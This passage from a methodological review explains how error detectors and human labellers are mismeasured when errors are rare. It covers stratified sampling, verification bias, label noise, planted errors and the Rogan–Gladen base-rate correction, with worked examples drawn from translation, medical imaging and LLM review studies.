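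Stratified sampling makes better use of the same effort. The company sorts the unflagged items into bands by how suspicious they look, checks a sample from each band, and weights each band's results by its size. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) used this method to estimate errors in translations from Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist canon. Three language models each translated 15,493 passages, producing 46,479 translations. Metzger ranked these by a preliminary risk score, which was higher for unusual source passages and for translations that differed from those of the other two models.

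He selected the 500 riskiest translations and 500 from each of five lower bands. Three other language models then labelled all 3,000, using human translations for reference. The estimated totals in the last column are calculated from each band's error rate and size.

| Risk band | Translations in the band | Labelled | Major errors in the sample | Estimated major errors in the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
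| Top 500 | 500 | 500 | 28.0% | 140 |
| Rest of the top 20% | 8,796 | 500 | 4.6% | 405 |
| 20–40% | 9,296 | 500 | 3.4% | 316 |
| 40–60% | 9,296 | 500 | 1.4% | 130 |
| 60–80% | 9,296 | 500 | 2.2% | 205 |
| Bottom 20% | 9,295 | 500 | 1.8% | 167 |

In the labelled sample, 6.9% of translations had major errors. After weighting, the estimate for all 46,479 translations was 2.9%, or about 1,363 major errors. Weighting changes the hit rate even more. A detector that flagged exactly the top 500 translations would catch 68% of the major errors in the sample but only about 10% of the estimated total.

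The study's main result needs the same caution. It uses a different score, from language models that rated each translation without a reference. The 10% of translations rated riskiest contained 82% of the major errors. This figure comes from the 3,000 labelled translations, which over-represent risky ones, so the share could be quite different across the whole collection. Metzger warns against treating raw percentages from the sample as rates for the full collection.

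Most of the uncertainty comes from the large bands with few errors. In the bottom band, nine of the 500 labelled translations had major errors. The confidence interval for that rate runs from 0.9% to 3.4%, which corresponds to between 84 and 316 major errors in the whole band. Each additional error in the sample would add about 19 to the estimated total. After labelling the riskiest items, a company should therefore spend most of its remaining effort on the large bands, even though reviewers will find few errors there.

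Weighted estimates from two months or two repositories can show that the hit rate differs between them, but not why. To find out more, the company can rerun its reviewer on the functions it has already labelled, once in a fresh context and once after each kind of history. This would give the same comparison as the planned experiment, but with real bugs.

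## How can human base-rate effects be kept out of the measurement?

The people who work with a detector may respond to how common errors are, even if the detector doesn't. They write the reference labels, often check only the items that the detector flagged, and decide whether a flag leads to a correction. If they do any of this differently when errors are rare, the detector's measured performance can change even though its verdicts haven't.

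### How labels can make an unchanged detector seem to fail

Suppose a detector flags 80% of faulty items and 1% of correct ones at every base rate. A company tests it on two sets of 10,000 items, one with 5,000 faulty items and the other with 100, and scores it against human labels. In both sets, the labellers wrongly mark 1% of correct items as faulty. They miss 7% of the faulty items in the first set and 30% in the second, the same miss rates as in the search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. Their mistakes are independent of the detector's.

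| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items that labellers mark as faulty | 4,650 | 70 |
| Correct items that labellers mark as faulty | 50 | 99 |
| Total labelled faulty | 4,700 | 169 |
| Number of these that the detector flags | 3,721 | 57 |
| Measured recall | 79% | 34% |
| True recall | 80% | 80% |

Measured recall falls from 79% to 34% because of the labellers' false alarms. At the 1% base rate, they mark 99 correct items as faulty, more than the 70 real errors they find. The detector rightly passes almost all of those 99 items, and each pass counts as a miss. Without the false labels, measured recall would be exactly 80%, because the errors the labellers miss include the same proportion of the detector's hits as of its misses. If the labellers missed only 7% of errors at both base rates but raised the same false alarms, measured recall would still fall to 39%.

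The detector's measured false-alarm rate falls too, from 6.2% to 1.2%. In the first set, the labellers overlook 350 errors, so the detector's correct flags on 280 of them count as false alarms. Because the measured hit and false-alarm rates both fall, the calculated criterion rises from 0.4 to 1.3, although its true value is 0.7 in both sets. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the detector had become stricter, the way people do when targets are rare.

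The labellers in this example miss more errors when errors are rare but raise as many false alarms as before. If they missed more only because they applied a stricter threshold, their false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.05%, and measured recall would be 75% instead of 34%. A company therefore needs to know how often its labellers mark correct items as faulty when errors are rare.

Measured recall also depends on whether the labellers and the detector miss the same errors. Suppose the labellers raise no false alarms, and their misses overlap with the detector's as much as possible. Measured recall would then be 86% at the 50% base rate. At the 1% base rate it would be 100%, because the labellers would have missed every error that the detector missed. The detector would seem to improve as errors became rarer. With the labellers' false alarms included, the figures would be 85% and 42%. If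 the labellers and the detector also raised false alarms on the same correct items, measured recall at the 1% base rate would again be 100%.

### How labellers respond to rare errors

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by having students label images of white blood cells. Students who knew that 10% of the cells in a block were cancerous missed 51% of the cancerous ones. Taking the majority vote of seven students slightly raised the miss rate, since a vote corrects a mistake only when most of the labellers don't make it.

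Voting does help when most labellers are right. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) compared single reviewers with majorities of three at the image-sharing company Pinterest. For two content policies, majority voting raised recall by about 3 percentage points and lowered the false-alarm rate, by 1.9 points for one policy and 1.3 for the other. Single reviewers must therefore have wrongly marked at least 1.9% of the acceptable items under the first policy. This makes the 1% in the worked example plausible, although test sets may contain more borderline items than an ordinary stream.

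Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment with 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images for prizes. Users got feedback on a third of the images, and the rest needed labels. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the images that needed labels and either 20% or 50% of the feedback images. When they made up 20% of the feedback images, individual users missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the others. At 50%, users missed fewer and raised more false alarms. Feedback may not explain the whole change, because using 50% also raised the share of cancerous cells among all the images from 20% to 30%.

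In the 20% condition, asking users for probabilities instead of yes/no answers produced the most accurate labels. The researchers used the feedback images, whose true labels they knew, to correct each user's probabilities and then to correct the average across nine users. The resulting labels missed about 9% of cancerous cells and had a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

That is a good result when 20% of items are positive, but it would be a poor basis for measuring recall when only 1% are. Among 10,000 items, such labellers would find 91 real errors but also mark 297 correct items as faulty. The detector from the worked example would then have a measured recall of about 20%. Reducing labellers' misses can make the measurement worse if it also increases their false alarms.

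Labellers' habits can also affect a detector trained on their labels. With 20% feedback, the combined yes/no labels missed 28% of cancerous cells, and image classifiers trained on them missed 24%. Both figures were lower with balanced feedback. A company that scored such a classifier against labels from the same people would overlook many of the errors that the classifier and the labellers shared.

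### What happens if nobody checks unflagged items

Verification bias arises when the detector's verdict affects whether anyone finds out the truth about an item. Arifin and Yusof (2025), in *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies*, give the example of 2,688 patients scanned for coronary artery disease, of whom only 471 went on to have the invasive examination that settles the diagnosis.

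| Scan result | Disease confirmed | Disease ruled out | Not examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 195 | 232 | 996 |
| Negative | 5 | 39 | 1,221 |

Among the patients doctors examined, the scan detected 195 of 200 cases, a hit rate of 97.5%. But doctors examined 30% of the patients with a positive scan and only 3.5% of those with a negative one, so most of the cases the scan missed were not counted.

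The Begg–Greenes correction assumes that the disease is as common among unexamined patients as among examined patients with the same scan result. This gives about 1,423 × 195/427 = 650 cases with a positive scan and 1,265 × 5/44 = 144 with a negative one, for a hit rate of 82%. The confidence interval is wide, from 68% to 93%, because the estimate of missed cases relies on only five patients. If doctors chose whom to examine partly by other signs of disease, the assumption fails. A model that allows for this gives a hit rate of 71%.

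The assumption would often fail for software too. The detector may pass code with a bug that later crashes a program, and people then examine the code because it is faulty.

Verification bias can also hide a real low-prevalence effect. Suppose people check every flag but only 5% of the items that the detector passes. If the detector catches 80 of 100 errors, they find one of its 20 misses, and measured recall is 80 out of 81, or 99%. If it catches only 40, they find three of its 60 misses, and measured recall is 93%. Measured recall has dropped by only six points, although true recall has halved. Weighting the results, as Metzger did with translations, fixes this when people choose the unflagged items at random.

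Statistics based only on flags can also get worse when a reviewer raises fewer false flags. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) defines a reviewer's false-positive rate as the share of its flags on unaltered papers that a panel judged clearly false. On machine-learning papers, a more structured prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9. But its total flags fell from 131 to 69, so its false-positive rate rose from 9% to 13%.

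Sometimes most of the problem is in the unflagged items. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examined AI labels for remote job postings and found that the remote jobs the labels missed accounted for all of the bias in a later analysis. Checking only the postings labelled as remote would not have found the missed jobs.

### Reviewing flags changes the base rate

A person who sees only flagged items works at a base rate equal to the detector's precision. In the worked example, that base rate is 45% when 1% of the stream is faulty. Flagging usually raises the base rate less on harder tasks. According to *HALLMARK*, about 16% of the flags from the best citation checkers are right when 2% of citations are fabricated. In *PremiseCheck* (2026), 4.8% of peer-review comments contain a factual error, compared with about 10–14% of the 5% flagged as most suspicious, a two- to threefold increase.

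Reviewers of flagged items may therefore miss fewer errors than people who read the whole stream. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* suggests that radiologists may perform better once AI has removed the cases least likely to show cancer. People are most likely to miss errors when they check the items that the detector passed, because errors are rarest there. In the worked example, only 20 of 9,821 such items (0.2%) are faulty. Audits of unflagged items thus need especially careful checks.

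Flags also influence people who see both flagged and unflagged items. In *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024), 152 people without medical training each judged 300 mammograms, 10% of which contained a cancer. A computer message correctly flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and wrongly flagged 90 of the 270 healthy images. Overall, participants missed more cancers on unflagged images and raised more false alarms on flagged ones. The difference in misses was larger when every image carried a message, so that the computer labelled some cancers as absent or unlikely.

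Participants had a stricter criterion for unflagged images, which may have been reasonable. The odds of cancer were four times as high on flagged images (20 to 90) as on unflagged ones (10 to 180), so someone who knew this should require more evidence on an unflagged image. The difference in criterion is still a problem for measurement, because a labeller who sees the detector's verdict will tend to repeat its misses and false alarms, making the detector look more accurate than it is.

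Showing flags later can reduce their influence on reviewers. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found that people missed fewer cancers, with no increase in false alarms, when they searched each mammogram before seeing the computer's marks. When people could choose whether to see the marks, they chose to see them on only 34% of images. A company should have reviewers record a verdict before they see any flags, and should use that verdict as the reference label.

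What people do with correct flags also affects results. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on payments in an American food-aid programme. When AI flagged 60% of detectable errors and reviewers corrected 80% of those, 17 jurisdictions reached their target for payment accuracy. The number was the same when AI flagged 80% and reviewers corrected 60%. Both combinations correct 48% of detectable errors, so the final error count can't show whether the AI or the reviewers caused the shortfall.

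### Better sources of truth

**Planted errors** provide a known answer without a human label. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) used a related method with real cases. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary work over nine months, slowly enough to leave the base rate almost unchanged. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half showed cancer.

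An error that a tester plants in code may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, so the miss rate for planted errors may not apply to ordinary work. Restoring a bug that developers once fixed is more realistic, but a language model may have seen the fix in its training data. The unaltered version may also contain errors. For most systems, the panel in *Auditing AI peer reviewers* judged fewer than 9% of the flags on unaltered astrophysics papers to be clearly false, so counting every flag on those papers as a false alarm would have been badly wrong. If people take part, planted errors can also work like the probe trials of Becker and colleagues by making reviewers better at finding the planted kind.

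In **blind relabelling**, new reviewers judge the disputed items without knowing the earlier labels, the detector's verdicts or the base rate of the original stream. In the worked example at 1%, the labellers or the detector marked 291 items as faulty, including 94 of the 100 real errors. The base rate among these items is therefore 32%, and adding known errors would bring it to 50%. If the new reviewers miss 7% of errors and wrongly flag 1% of correct items, the detector's measured recall on the 291 items is 84%, much closer to the true 80% than the original measurement of 34%.

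The new figure is slightly too high because nobody rechecks the six errors that both the labellers and the detector missed. Reviewers of a balanced set may also be more willing to mark doubtful items as faulty. If the old and new reviewers find the same errors hard to spot, relabelling will repeat some of the original mistakes.

**Execution or proof** can establish whether an error is real without relying on anyone's threshold for calling something an error. A test that fails on the faulty version of a function and passes on the repaired one shows that the fault is real, however rare such faults are. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) found that executable material was the only well-represented type of vulnerability data in which most examples met both of the survey's criteria.

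This works only for errors that someone can demonstrate. *One note in three* (2026) looked for errors in medical notes written by AI. Its checkers, also AI models, confirmed 32% of suspected wrong doses or values, but only about 5–6% of suspected errors in three categories that need more judgement, including omissions. A test set restricted to provable errors would contain few omissions, even if they were common in practice. Code can also pass a test and still be wrong. *ScopeBench* (2026), which checks whether agents stay within their permitted tasks, therefore treats mechanically verified violations as a lower bound and has a language model look for others.

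### Testing people and detectors on the same items

A 2×2 experiment can separate the effect of rarity on a detector from its effect on the people who label the data. People and the detector judge the same target functions in two streams, one with 50% faulty functions and one with 1%. The correct answers come from planted errors that the company has confirmed by running the code. Because people remember what they have seen, the company randomly assigns each person to only one stream. Nobody sees the detector's flags. If the detector is a language model, it should receive the same earlier items and feedback as the people, or the comparison will partly measure differences in the information they were given.

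The company can then calculate the detector's recall in each stream twice, once against the known truth and once against the labels that people wrote in that stream. For the detector in the worked example, recall is 80% in both streams against the known truth, but 79% and 34% against the labels, so the fall would come from the labels. If recall also falls against the known truth, the detector itself has changed.

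The experiment should also record how much each reviewer checks. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed financial briefs and could look up each figure, with each lookup taking a stated amount of time. It looked up more figures when the prompt correctly stated a higher error rate. In one experiment, it corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. A language model may therefore miss rare errors because it checks less, as people do when they stop searching early. The study tested only one model and did not test people.

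The human part would take 1,000 hours at a base rate of 1%, because getting 300 judgements of faulty functions requires 30,000 judgements in total, at two minutes each. A base rate of 5% would reduce this to 200 hours but would test people on faults that are less rare.

A related design varies both the base rate and whether readers have AI support. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) came close to this in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*. They compared radiologists' original screening verdicts with new readings of the same mammograms in a set where half the women had cancer. The radiologists read this set without AI and then, after a six-week break, with it. Nobody read with AI at the ordinary base rate, so the study can't show whether AI support changes the effect of rarity. The radiologists had also always seen the images before they read them with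 AI.

### Correcting the estimated error rate

To study rare errors in a real stream, a company also has to know how rare they are. The share of items that a detector flags, q, is a poor estimate of the base rate θ because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. With a hit rate r and a false-alarm rate f, the flagged share is

q = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models:

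θ = (q − f) / (r − f)

The detector in the worked example flags 1.79% of the stream when 1% is faulty. With r = 80% and f = 1%, the correction gives 0.79/79 = 1%, which is correct. But if f is really 1.5%, the same flagged share implies a base rate of only 0.37%.

Estimating f precisely enough takes many correct items. If the detector flags 10 of 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for f runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, and the corrected base rate could be from zero to 1.6%. If it flags 100 of 10,000, the range for the corrected base rate narrows to 0.7% to 1.2%.

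Pinterest uses language models to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its policies. Dobi and colleagues explain that false alarms cause most of the error when violations are rare. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and a hit rate of 90% make the measured rate 90% too high. Pinterest still reports the uncorrected rate by default, but corrects it when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the model's results and people's results approaches the smallest change the company wants to detect. The detector in this example would need the correction under the first rule, because its false-alarm rate is more than half the measured rate.

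The correction also becomes unstable when r is close to f, because it then divides by a number near zero (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). Nor does it help when a detector flags nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language-model judge reported no defects in one set of conversations, which left nothing to correct. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) searched police crash reports for cases involving pregnancy, which had a base rate near one in a thousand. To avoid the problem of such a low base rate, it applied the correction only to a preselected group in which these cases were far more common.

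Errors in human labels can get back into the correction. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that the formula for q also applies to human labellers. At the 1% base rate, the labellers in the worked example mark 1.69% of items as faulty. If the company measures the detector against their labels, it gets an r of about 34% and an f of about 1.2%, and the correction then returns 1.69% instead of the true 1%.

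The correction also assumes that r and f are the same in the stream as in the set where the company measured them. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) states this as a limitation of its estimates. For research on rare errors, the assumption is circular. Suppose the detector becomes stricter in a stream with 1% errors, and its hit rate falls to 40% and its false-alarm rate to 0.5%. It then flags about 0.9% of items. Correcting with the old rates of 80% and 1% would give a base rate slightly below zero, and the company would conclude that the stream contained no errors.
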